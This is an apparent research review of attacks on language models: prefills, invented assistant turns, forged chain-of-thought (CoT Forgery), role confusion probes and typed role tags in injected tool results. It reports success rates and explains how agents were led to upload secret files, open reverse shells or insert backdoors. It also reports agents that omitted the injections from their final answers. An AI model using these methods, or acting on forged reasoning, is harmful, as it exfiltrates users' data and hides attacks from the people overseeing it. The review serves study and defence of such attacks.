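A client can also invent earlier turns in the conversation. Because the API is stateless, the client sends the history with each request, including the model's earlier answers, and most systems have no proof that the model wrote them. The client can therefore add a turn in which the model accepted unusual rules or complied with a similar request, then follow it with a new user message. The model then treats the invented turn as its own earlier output.

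Do included this method in a test of 11 models from four providers. He made 420 attempts on each model, using 14 kinds of prefill, to obtain malicious code or the model's hidden instructions. The attempts succeeded 15.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8.3% against Claude Sonnet 4, 1.4% against GPT-4o and 0.5% against GPT-4o mini. Most successful attempts used an invented exchange in which the model had agreed to drop its restrictions or enter a special mode.

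It is hard to say how much the invented exchange contributed, because each attempt also ended with a prefill and Do gives no success rate for the same requests without tampering. All four models are old by now, and Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 4 from its own API in June 2026.

Do's rates are much lower than those of Struppek and colleagues, but they aren't directly comparable. Do reports the share of individual attempts that succeed, while an any-attack rate counts a request as a success if at least one of 115 attempts works. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one of 115 would succeed 99.7% of the time. Real attempts on the same request are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a persistent attacker can still do much better than a low rate per attempt suggests.

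Someone who controls the API request can still invent earlier assistant turns when prefills are banned. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the prefill ban for Claude 4.6 and later models does not affect assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation. Agno, a framework for building agents, uses this to keep older programs working. If a conversation for a recent Claude model ends with an assistant message, Agno adds a user message after it, by default the word "continue". The model then receives the assistant message as an earlier turn. That text can still influence the model, but the model starts its own turn afresh and can disagree with it.

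A reasoning block is tied to the earlier turns of the conversation, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that breaks this tie fails by default. But a client can remove the block, as suggested in the error message, and an entirely invented history doesn't have to include a reasoning block.

### Message lists that nobody checks

An ordinary user normally controls only the user message, but can gain much more control if the application relies on their browser to supply the conversation history. Suppose the office agent's chat page stores the conversation in the browser and sends the full message list to the company's server each time. The server adds the company's secret API key and forwards the list to the model provider. An employee can edit the list with the browser's built-in tools before it is sent, and so has nearly the same powers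 as someone who controls the API request.

The employee could, for example, insert a turn in which the agent confirms that a manager approved sending contracts outside the company. If the list can include tool results, they could forge one containing an email from the manager. If the model's traces are in plain text, they could also edit those. The provider would receive a well-formed request with a valid key and could not tell which parts came from the company's software.

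Do advises companies to reject any request whose last message has the assistant role. This stops only a prefill at the end of the request, although he describes it as eliminating the attack. An invented assistant turn followed by a user message still passes the check. A company can prevent both by storing the conversation on its own server and accepting only the text of the newest message from the browser. The server should assign the role itself, because otherwise a user could label their message as an instruction from the company.

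### What prefilling is for, and who still allows it

Developers routinely used prefilling for years. An older guide from Anthropic recommended it for skipping introductory phrases, keeping Claude in character during role-play and enforcing a format such as JSON. If the answer already begins with an opening brace, the model is very likely to continue in JSON. Developers also used prefills to resume interrupted answers and to get past unnecessary refusals. But Anthropic did not support prefills together with extended thinking, so a client could begin Claude's answer but not its reasoning, except by replaying a genuine encrypted block.

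Researchers, including Hao, Yang, von Recum and their colleagues, use prefills to evaluate models. When a provider bans prefills, outsiders can no longer run such experiments on its models in the same way, though they can still run them on open-weight models.

Anthropic ended support for prefills with Claude Opus 4.6, which it launched on 5 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Anthropic says its models now follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. It recommends using plain instructions instead, or structured outputs, a feature that holds an answer to a given format. To resume an interrupted answer, a developer can quote its last words in a user message and ask Claude to continue. Anthropic does not mention attacks as a reason for the change.

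In a forum post that Do quotes, an OpenAI engineer praised prefilling as a tool but ruled it out because "it gets around some of our policy/safety training". An undated forum post is weaker evidence of OpenAI's current rule than documentation would be.

Google allowed prefills on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that did worst in Do's test, but its *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* now tells developers to make sure that their chat software does not attempt prefilling. The *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) include a rule about the last turn's role in their list of changes that may break existing programs.

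| Where the model runs | What happens to a prefill | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4.6 and later | The request fails | Anthropic's documentation |
| Anthropic, earlier models such as Haiku 4.5 | Claude continues from it | Anthropic's documentation |
| Google, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google tells developers not to send one | Google's documentation |
| OpenAI's own API | OpenAI does not offer the feature | Forum post and provider table in Do's article |
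| Amazon Bedrock, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B | The request fails | Do's test |
| Microsoft Azure, GPT-4o | The service accepts it, but the model may back out | Do's test |
| A company's own server running vLLM, Ollama or TGI | The server accepts it by default | Do's article |

Whether a model can be prefilled depends on the server that receives the request. Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, rejected Do's prefills for DeepSeek-R1, but Struppek and colleagues could prefill the same model freely on their own machines. A company that changes provider or adds an intermediary may therefore lose the protection without noticing.

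### Why no rule binds someone who runs open weights

Whoever runs an open-weight model assembles the whole context, and so decides where the model starts writing. If their server software rejects prefills, they can change a few lines of code or use another program. OpenAI can refuse prefills for the models it hosts, but it cannot stop people who run its open-weight model gpt-oss from writing the start of the model's reasoning. Hosted services can also screen requests and answers with separate filters, which someone running a model locally can leave out.

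Once someone has a model's weights, the only remaining protection is the model's own training, and they can alter that too. Struppek and colleagues compared their prefills with "abliterated" models, whose weights have been edited to remove refusals. The edited models gave harmful help on 78% to 98% of the requests, about as often as the unedited models did when an attacker could try every prefill. The researchers then used GPT-5.2 to compare pairs of harmful responses for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the prefilled response higher in 87% of cases for gpt-oss-120b, but rated the edited model's response higher in 86% and 92% of cases for the two versions of Qwen3-Next.

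For someone who has the weights, prefilling is often just an easier way to get help that they could also get by editing the model. It is more useful to an attacker who cannot change the weights but can send prefills to a server that accepts them, such as a company's own installation of vLLM that employees or customers can reach.

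## Why does a model take someone else's text for its own reasoning?

The most developed answer is role confusion, which Ye and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. On their account, a text's style outweighs its role tag, so text that imitates a role gains that role's authority. A model therefore relies on someone else's text as it would on its own reasoning if the text reads like that reasoning.

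A model needs to trust its own reasoning, or it would have to derive each conclusion again before acting on it. In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues argue that this trust makes reasoning more privileged in practice than the user's message, which a model may question or refuse. An attacker cannot get the same trust by typing the reasoning tag into a message, because the provider's software turns a typed tag into ordinary characters, but the attacker can still word the message in any way.

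In normal use, the text under the reasoning tag also reads like reasoning, so a model that relies on style to recognise its own reasoning seldom makes mistakes. It makes them when someone deliberately puts text under a tag that doesn't match its style.

### Forged reasoning in a user message

Ye and colleagues developed CoT (chain of thought) Forgery in late 2025 for a contest to attack OpenAI's models, which OpenAI ran and they won. At the time, OpenAI's reasoning models wrote their traces in a distinctive clipped style, with a lot of discussion of what the safety rules allowed. The researchers think this style came from deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches a model to reason about safety policies before it answers.

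The researchers automated the attack with another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave it a harmful request and samples of the target's reasoning style, and it wrote a short passage in that style concluding that an invented policy allowed the request. The researchers then sent the request and the passage to the target in one user message. They did not revise the passage if the attack failed.

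Ye and colleagues tested forged reasoning on six OpenAI models, using the 313 harmful requests of StrongREJECT, a standard test. The models were o4-mini (April 2025), and gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and three sizes of GPT-5 (all August 2025). Without forged reasoning, 0% to 4% of the requests succeeded. With it, the success rate rose above 80% for o4-mini and both gpt-oss models, and to between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models. The average across all six was about 60%.

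The same attack also succeeded on other companies' models, in 92% of requests to GLM-4.6, 84% to Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% to MiniMax-M2. The researchers give no baseline with these figures, so it is unclear how much the forgery added.

On gpt-oss-120b, CoT Forgery succeeded almost as often as Struppek and colleagues' attack, which used an imitated safety assessment. CoT Forgery needs only a user message, while their attack required control over the start of the trace.

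### Forged reasoning in a web page

The second test used an agent that could run commands on a computer. The agent had to summarise a Wikipedia page, and its workspace contained a file of simulated passwords and keys. The researchers prepared 100 pages in two versions. One version contained a hidden command to upload the file to an outside server, and the other followed the same kind of command with a paragraph of forged reasoning that justified the upload.

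The command alone worked 0% to 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. Adding the forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model tested. These figures count attempts to send the file, whether or not it arrived, so they may overstate how many files an attacker would receive, but they are a suitable measure of how often the text misled the agent.

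In one transcript the researchers published, the user had warned the agent not to execute malicious commands from the page. The agent noted in its own reasoning that uploading secrets was not allowed, but then followed the forged approval and sent the file.

### Changing the argument and changing the wording

In tests by Ye and colleagues, the quality of a forged passage's argument evidently made little difference to whether it succeeded. They replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt or owned a lucky coin. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%.

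The models could have produced this result without taking the text for their own reasoning, if they accepted any statement about what the rules allow, however absurd and whoever wrote it. In that case, they should also accept the same statement in ordinary prose. The researchers tested this by having the auxiliary model reword each forgery in more normal language while keeping its content. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, with sharp drops on all six models.

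If the office agent behaved like these models, a supplier could get it to send a confidential file by giving even a bad reason, as long as the reason was written in the style of the agent's own thinking.

### A probe for perceived roles

The behavioural tests show which texts work, but not what happens inside the model. To study this, Ye and colleagues built "role probes". A model represents every token at each layer as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which also reflects the text before that token. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from these numbers, in this case the role of the text.

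In ordinary conversations, text under the reasoning tag nearly always reads like reasoning, so a probe trained on them could learn to recognise the style instead of the tag. The researchers therefore took 250 passages of neutral text, mostly from the web, and put each one under five tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the passages were identical under every tag, the probe could learn only how the tag changed the hidden states.

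The probe is linear. It gives each role r a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state h_t of token t, and converts the five scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(r | h_t) = exp(w_r · h_t + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h_t + b_s)

Training sets the weights w and the constants b, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the roles. The researchers then define

CoTness(t) = P(CoT | h_t)

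A CoTness of 85% means that the probe predicts, from a token's hidden state, an 85% probability that the token is under the reasoning tag. Userness, Toolness, Assistantness and Systemness are the same measure for the other roles.

The researchers first tried the probe on a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, the user's messages 3% and the model's answers 5%. This suggested that the probe worked on conversations, even though it had never seen one in training. When they deleted all the tags, the reasoning still averaged 83%. When they put the entire conversation under the user tag, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

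A probe that had learned only the effect of tags responded just as strongly to text with no reasoning tag if it was written like reasoning. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "written like reasoning" in largely the same way, and that style usually overrides the tag when the two conflict.

They found a similar pattern for other roles in four open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they moved users' messages from 200 real conversations under the tool tag, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, though it should have dropped to almost nothing. Under the correct tag, it was between 84% and nearly 100%.

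So the tag did have some effect, and later work by Illendula and colleagues suggests that tags matter in attacks too. In a case study by Hao and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 described the same hint differently depending on where it was, which also suggests that tags matter. The researchers did not set out to copy the model's style, so the tag may have more influence when the style gives no clear signal.

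### Probe readings during attacks

Ye and colleagues next applied the probe to their StrongREJECT attacks on gpt-oss-20b. The forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. The reworded forgeries averaged 29%, and the probe mostly identified them correctly as user text. The researchers suggest that the forgeries score higher than genuine reasoning because they pack more of its typical phrases into less text.

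They also removed individual features of the style to see which ones mattered:

| Change to the forged reasoning | CoTness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75% | 58% |
| The phrase "The user" replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five typical phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped sentences turned into standard prose | 42% | 26% |
| All style removed | 20% | 10% |

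Sentence structure had the largest effect, but replacing one two-word phrase lowered the success rate by 19 points. The space before a word can also matter. At the start of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, "The" has no space before it, which makes it a different token from "The" in the middle of a text. The token without the space raised CoTness strongly, and the other did not.

The order of the rows is more reliable than the exact values. The table is supposed to describe gpt-oss-20b, but its 61% for unchanged forgeries matches the average of all six models, and gpt-oss-20b alone exceeded 80% in the main test. The 20% CoTness in the last row also differs from the 29% the paper gives elsewhere.

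The researchers then pooled 626 attempts, the 313 forgeries in both their original and reworded forms, and grouped them by CoTness. The attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% of the time in the group with the highest. The probe measured CoTness from the input alone, before the model had generated any of its response.

### Commands that claim to come from the user

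Role confusion should also explain ordinary prompt injections, in which a model mistakes a command in a web page for a request from the user. Users have no uniform style that the researchers could remove, so the researchers instead placed the same command, to upload a secret file, in 212 different frames. Some frames said the text came from the user, some attributed it to a tool, some copied the message format of another company's model, and some gave no source.

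A bare statement of this kind changed how gpt-oss-20b represented the command. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of all frames but all of the top 5% by Userness. In 1,000 attempted attacks on an agent, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

The researchers also checked whether Userness predicted success among frames that declared the same role. They fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure):

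log(odds of success) = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + an adjustment for the declared role

By this estimate, raising Userness by 10 percentage points multiplies the odds of a successful attack by e^0.601, or about 1.8. An attack with a 20% chance of success would then have about a 31% chance. The coefficient's standard error is 1.30, so its size is uncertain, but it is clearly above zero.

For the system role, position in the context mattered more than style. Untagged text at the very beginning had a Systemness close to 100%. When the researchers moved gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt 100 tokens further in but kept its correct tag, its Systemness was only about 5%. They also built 160 cases in which the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, and used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict which one the model would follow. This prediction scored 0.74 on a scale where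 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a prediction based on text length scored 0.59. This suggests that what the probes measure also affects behaviour outside attacks, though it predicts that behaviour only moderately well.

### Does role confusion cause the attacks to succeed?

In the rewording experiment, the researchers changed the wording but kept the request and the argument, and the success rate fell. This supports the claim that wording affects the success rate, but it does not show that the wording worked by changing the role that the model perceived. Rewording changes many features of a text at once, and some of them may affect compliance in other ways, for instance by making an approval seem less final.

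The probe is meant to fill this gap, but the results for forged reasoning show only a correlation, and it is weaker than the rise from 9% to 90% makes it look. Half of the 626 texts were in the original style and half were reworded. gpt-oss-20b complied with over 80% of the originals, while the reworded ones succeeded about 10% of the time on average across models, so a probe that only told the two versions apart would produce most of the same rise. A better test is whether CoTness predicts success among forgeries written in the same style.

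Owain Mogford, whose job is to find weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them, reproduced the main effects on gpt-oss-20b in June 2026 and found that this prediction failed when the style was held constant. About 95% of the difference between the hidden states of original and reworded forgeries lay outside the directions that the role probe measures. Mogford compares the probe to a thermometer, which can show that someone has a fever, though cooling the thermometer won't cure them.

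Mogford then tried to change the model's perception directly, without altering the text, by "steering", which means adding a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs. Steering towards reasoning raised CoTness but hardly changed the success rate. Reworded forgeries steered to a CoTness of about 93% succeeded 25% of the time, while original forgeries with the same CoTness succeeded 75% of the time.

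A control run by Mogford showed that the method was too weak to detect a cause, so this result is not strong evidence against role confusion. The control steered along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks, which should change compliance if anything does, but compliance barely changed. Replacing the forgery's hidden states with those of the reworded version cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size cut it just as much. With only 16 harmful requests, the experiments don't settle whether role confusion makes the attacks work.

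In a reply to Mogford, Charles Ye agreed that the direction a probe finds measures the perceived role and does not cause the behaviour. Ye also accepted that the rewording experiment is hard to interpret because so much changes at once. He suggested that forgeries in a single style differ too little in CoTness for CoTness to predict anything.

Ye bases the causal argument on the 212 frames instead. This resembles the use of instrumental variables in economics, where researchers who cannot set a cause directly vary something that should affect the outcome only through that cause. Here, the command stays the same while the frame changes, and Userness and success rise together. Ye argues that any other factor that explained this would have to vary with real tags, respond to false declarations and influence compliance, and that such a factor would be the same thing as the perceived role.

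The argument holds only if the frames work through role confusion alone. A frame that copies a chat message might also make the command stand out from the surrounding web page, so the model is less likely to overlook it. The regression reduces this worry, because Userness still predicted success when the declared role was the same. However, frames that declare the same role still differ in their formatting. Even so, the evidence for role confusion is stronger for commands that pose as the user's than for forged reasoning.

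### When a readable role does not control behaviour

Later experiments on other models gave mixed results. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) steered models along the role axis between user text and tool text. On gpt-oss-20b, this alone changed how often injected commands succeeded. That is the kind of direct causal evidence that Mogford could not obtain for reasoning. Successful attacks also had higher Userness than failed ones at all 12 layers examined. On Qwen3-30B, equally strong steering along the same axis had no effect on the success rate, and Userness did not predict success.

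Ye and colleagues found that style outweighs tags in four models, including a version of Qwen3-30B. Role confusion may therefore be present in a model's hidden states without determining whether the model obeys an injected command. Even on gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich found that the injected text read as more tool-like than the legitimate record beside it in 96% of samples. This does not fit a simple account in which injections succeed by passing for the user's own words.

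Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, show that a probe can identify a role accurately and still be a poor guide to what causes the model's behaviour. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B some commands to carry out and others only to process as text, such as a calculation inside a note to be summarised. A probe distinguished the two cases with a score of 0.92, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role found in the probe's training examples.

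The researchers then edited the hidden states along the direction that separated instructions from data and checked whether the model chose a different tool. Edits at layers 18 to 22 changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases. Edits at layers 8 to 16 never changed it, although the role could already be read from the hidden states before the later layers.

In simulated attacks on an agent, however, editing along this role direction left the attack success rate close to its original 34.6%. Editing along a direction that Yu and colleagues derived from the difference between successful and failed attacks lowered it to 21.2%. By "role", they mean whether the model should carry out a command, which is not quite the same as the tag around the command, so the study does not directly contradict Ye and colleagues. But it shows that a high probe score is not enough to identify what drives the model's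 behaviour.

### Which models the evidence covers

Ye and colleagues probed four models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters and left larger models to future work. Their evidence on forged reasoning is narrower, because they measured the CoTness of attacks only on gpt-oss-20b. The comparison of four models covered text in the style of users and assistants. They note that a linear probe can separate reasoning from other roles in fewer models than it can separate users from assistants, and that separating reasoning works especially well in gpt-oss-20b.

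The six OpenAI models in the main behavioural test are also 16 to 20 months old. According to the same write-up, the leading closed models mostly resisted CoT Forgery by June 2026. The researchers believe these models have learned to reject passages that do not sound like their own thinking, but still do not track the tags properly. If so, the attack might work again with a closer imitation.

A model that becomes suspicious of anything resembling a trace may also begin to discount its own genuine traces, and people who read them would then learn less about what it is going to do. Ye and colleagues did not test this with their probes, which need hidden states that outsiders cannot access in closed models.

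## What happens when an agent reads a document containing forged reasoning?

When the attack works, the agent treats the forged text as a decision it has already made and uses its own tools to carry it out. Its final answer often doesn't mention this. How often the attack works depends heavily on the model. In an agent test by Illendula and colleagues, the most effective forged text worked in 50% of runs on one model and 2% on another.

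### From the contract to the email

Suppose the office agent's supplier adds a passage to the contract, in a part of the file that people don't see. The passage imitates the agent's notes to itself and describes sending a confidential price list to an outside address as approved and as the next step in the job. An employee then asks the agent for a summary of the contract, as usual.

1. The agent calls the tool that opens the contract. The client returns the full text under the tool tag, including the hidden passage.
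2. The model writes its next stretch of reasoning, with the contract directly above it. If it recognises the passage as part of the contract, it goes on with the summary. If it takes the passage for its own thinking, it plans to send the price list as part of the job.
3. The model calls the tools that open the price list and send it. The agent has permission to use both, so the client runs the commands.
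4. The model writes the summary and emails it to purchasing, as the employee asked.

The model itself wrote the reasoning in step 2, so a check for tampering with the trace would find nothing wrong.

Researchers count these attacks as successful at different points. Ye and colleagues counted every attempt to upload a file in their web-page test as a success, while Illendula and colleagues counted an agent attack only if it achieved its whole aim, which gives lower rates.

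### When the plan reaches the agent's own reasoning

The second step seems to decide the outcome. *Breaking ReAct Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that follow ReAct, a common design in which the model repeatedly writes a thought, takes an action and reads the result. The study used 510 attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides commands in the results of simulated tools. Each attack called for one harmful action, such as transferring money.

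The researchers placed a harmless request, such as a small sum, next to the harmful command. They called this the "foot-in-the-door" attack, after the psychological finding that people who grant a small favour are more likely to grant a larger one. Across four models and eight kinds of harmless request, the average success rate rose from 41.9% to 76.4%. On GPT-4o mini it rose from 9.3% to 54.1%. The attack worked better when the harmless request came first.

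These rates leave out invalid outputs, such as calls to tools that don't exist. According to the preprint by Nakash and colleagues, about 28% of outputs were invalid with the plain command and 10% with the harmless request added. Counting every run would widen the gap between the two averages from about 35 points to about 42.

To find out why the attack worked, the researchers wrote a thought directly into the agent's reasoning. This test shows what happens once the model has accepted the plan, though the author of a document cannot insert thoughts this way. When the thought contained the intention to obey the plain command, the agents carried out the harmful action in 78% to 98% of valid runs, depending on the model. When the tool result also contained a harmless calculation, the average was 97.1%. A thought that mentioned only the calculation raised the average from 81.8% to 93.0%.

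Nakash and colleagues conclude that these agents judge whether an action is safe mainly while writing the thought, and seldom reconsider afterwards. Some agents expressed hesitation or objected in the thought but went ahead anyway. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and wrote thoughts because the prompt told them to, so the rates may not hold for models trained to reason.

### Forged thoughts in a single message

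The first of the two studies by Illendula and colleagues, which used 150 fictional customer records, involved no tools. In initial tests without forged reasoning, the models refused every request for the data.

The researchers wrote 100 short messages of three broad types. Some invented trust or authority, for example a thought that the model had already verified the user's identity. Others imitated the structure of a model's reasoning, and the rest contained fake records of an earlier session. Each message had two versions, one with the forged text inside thinking tags and one without the tags, which many open-weight models use to enclose their reasoning. The researchers sent every version ten times to each of three models, 6,000 runs in total.

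A run counted as a leak if any complete value from the records appeared in the model's reasoning or answer.

| Model | Runs that leaked, with tags | Runs that leaked, without tags | Share of leaks that appeared only in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 3.8% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.5% | 9.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 10.6% | 11.8% | 22.3% |

The tags more than tripled the leak rate on GLM-5.3-Flash. Most of the increase came from the messages that imitated the structure of reasoning. Their success rate rose from 1.2% to 17.5%. The tags made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

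Each set of 1,000 runs uses 100 messages ten times each, so it provides less information than 1,000 different messages would. In the worst case, all ten repeats of a message would give the same result, and the sample would be equivalent to only 100 runs. The difference on GLM-5.3-Flash would then still be larger than chance would normally produce, but the difference on Qwen3.8-27B would not.

The low overall rates are weak evidence about whether imitating a model's style makes the attack more effective. The messages were short and not written for any particular model, and some, such as a made-up instruction from an administrator, hardly resemble reasoning.

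About a fifth of the 629 leaking runs exposed data only in the trace. In some runs the model concluded that it was probably under attack and still wrote protected data in its reasoning. An attacker benefits from such a leak only if they can read the trace, but a filter that checks only final answers would miss the leak.

Illendula and colleagues warn that removing the tags may move leaks into the trace. Without tags, 28.9% of leaks on GLM-5.3-Flash and 33.7% on Qwen3.8-27B appeared only in the trace. Measured per 1,000 runs, the warning holds only for Qwen3.8-27B, where these trace-only leaks rose from 18 to 33. On GLM-5.3-Flash they fell from 19 to 11 because leaks of every kind became rarer.

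### Agents that summarise a poisoned document

For the second study, Illendula and colleagues built an isolated network with three machines: one for the agent, one for the attacker and one that stored the organisation's code. They hid five secrets among the agent's files and asked the agent to summarise a business document. Text inside the document directed it towards one of two other tasks:

- In the "reverse shell" task, the agent had to open a connection through which the attacker's machine could send commands and read the secrets. This needed one critical step.
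- In the "backdoor" task, the agent had to download a project from the code server, insert a hidden way in for the attacker and upload the altered version. This needed several steps in the right order.

The researchers prepared three texts for each task. The first was an ordinary injection that presented the task as a security exercise. For the other two, they openly asked each target model, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2, to complete that exercise and copied the reasoning it wrote, which gave them one text in each model's style. They tried every text on both models, with and without thinking tags, 50 times each. They started each of the 1,200 runs from fresh copies of the machines and read every transcript by hand.

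| Model attacked | Style of the text | Reverse shell, tags | Reverse shell, no tags | Backdoor, tags | Backdoor, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax reasoning | 42% | 8% | 50% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | GLM reasoning | 20% | 6% | 14% | 2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Ordinary injection | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | MiniMax reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | GLM reasoning | 16% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
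| GLM-5.2 | Ordinary injection | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MiniMax-M2.5 was most vulnerable to its own reasoning inside thinking tags. Without the tags, the success rate fell to about a fifth. GLM-5.2 was much harder to mislead. Its own reasoning succeeded in 16% of the reverse-shell runs but never led it to complete the longer backdoor task. The ordinary injections aimed at the same actions never succeeded.

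### What the employee would see

An employee who reads only the final answer would usually see no sign of the forged reasoning. Illendula and colleagues recorded how often the final answer left the injected text unmentioned, whether or not the attack succeeded. For ordinary injections this share was between 0% and 18%, so the agents nearly always warned the user. For text in the style of reasoning it was much higher:

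| Model attacked | Style of the text | Reverse shell, tags | Reverse shell, no tags | Backdoor, tags | Backdoor, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax reasoning | 71% | 65% | 68% | 40% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | GLM reasoning | 80% | 91% | 77% | 84% |
| GLM-5.2 | MiniMax reasoning | 92% | 22% | 86% | 42% |
| GLM-5.2 | GLM reasoning | 100% | 98% | 90% | 90% |

Some of these percentages, such as 71%, are impossible with exactly 50 runs, so a few runs must be missing from the counts.

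The researchers conclude that thinking tags make agents less likely to disclose an injection. Their figures support this for injections in MiniMax's style, most clearly on GLM-5.2. For injections in GLM's style, the tags made almost no difference on GLM-5.2, and MiniMax-M2.5 disclosed tagged injections slightly more often than untagged ones.

An agent may fail to mention forged reasoning whether or not the attack succeeds. In the reverse-shell task, GLM-5.2 never opened the shell after reading MiniMax's tagged reasoning, but in 92% of those runs it didn't mention the text. It may have skipped a strange passage that was irrelevant to the summary. Even so, the employee would not learn that the supplier had attempted an attack. When the document contained GLM-5.2's own tagged reasoning, the model didn't mention it in any run of the same task, including all the runs in which the attack succeeded.

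Other kinds of injection can also leave a clean final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no clue. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark an urgent message about a deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation and try again as often as they liked, which a supplier normally cannot do.

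### How much can 50 runs show?

With 50 runs, the true success rate may be quite far from the observed one. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that fit an observed count. For an observed rate p in n runs, its 95% limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

MiniMax-M2.5 opened the reverse shell in 21 of 50 runs with its own tagged reasoning (42%, with a confidence interval of about 29% to 56%). Without tags, it did so in 4 of 50 runs (8%, with an interval of about 3% to 19%). The intervals do not overlap, so the effect of the tags on this model is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for GLM-5.2 is weaker, because it opened the shell in 8 of 50 runs with tags and 1 without, and those intervals overlap slightly.

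If an attack never succeeds in 50 runs, the upper limit on its success rate is z²/(n + z²), or about 7%. A supplier whose text worked 7% of the time could still benefit from sending it to many companies.

The intervals also cover only the random variation between runs of the same text. All 1,200 runs used just six texts, three for each task, and a reworded version might do much better or worse. The 0% for ordinary injections therefore comes from only two texts. Both announced a hidden security exercise, which probably made them easy to notice. Plain commands have worked more often elsewhere, such as 26% of the time in Ye and colleagues' test of gpt-oss-20b.

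### The imitation also contains the target's plan

Illendula and colleagues took each model's reasoning from a run in which that model was working on the malicious task. The text therefore contains both the model's style and its plan, including the steps, their order and the commands to use. MiniMax-M2.5 may have followed its own reasoning more often because the style was familiar, or because it could easily carry out the plan. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate these explanations.

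The comparison with ordinary injections has the same problem. The ordinary injection described an exercise for the reader to do, while the copied reasoning showed a model that had already agreed to do it. Hao and colleagues found that a finished decision in the trace can change an answer even when the text doesn't imitate the model's style, so the decision may explain part of the effect.

An experiment could separate the effect of style from that of the plan by rewording MiniMax's plan in GLM's style and GLM's plan in MiniMax's style, then testing all four combinations on both models. If style matters most, MiniMax-M2.5 should follow GLM's plan more often when it is written in MiniMax's style. Ye and colleagues made a related comparison in user messages when they reworded their forgeries but kept the argument. Nobody has yet done the same with the agent tasks.

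The comparison between tagged and untagged text does not have this problem, because the wording and the plan were identical in both.

### Do tags matter more than style?

The effect of thinking tags on MiniMax-M2.5 does not necessarily contradict Ye and colleagues' claim that style outweighs tags, because the two studies changed different tags. Ye and colleagues changed the genuine role tags, which software places around a whole message or tool result. Illendula and colleagues left the genuine tool tag in place and added thinking tags inside the document.

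In both studies, the genuine tag failed to protect the model. The attacker controls a typed tag, just as they control style. A typed tag resembles the plain-text claims about roles in Ye and colleagues' 212 frames. Their later write-up describes the real tag as "just one signal among many". On this view, a typed tag and a familiar style are two cues for the same role, and a document with both is more convincing than one with only one of them.

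*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, provides the clearest evidence that typed tags have an effect of their own. The researchers hid commands in tool results, first as plain text and then with the same words inside typed system and user tags in the target model's format. They used two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. AgentDojo simulates work with bank accounts, travel bookings and the messaging service Slack.

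| Model | InjecAgent, plain | InjecAgent, typed tags | AgentDojo, plain | AgentDojo, typed tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |

The average success rate rose from 15.1% to 45.9% on InjecAgent and from 5.2% to 32.1% on AgentDojo. On InjecAgent, the rate changed least for Grok-2, and the researchers suggest this is because its format has no strong role markers to imitate.

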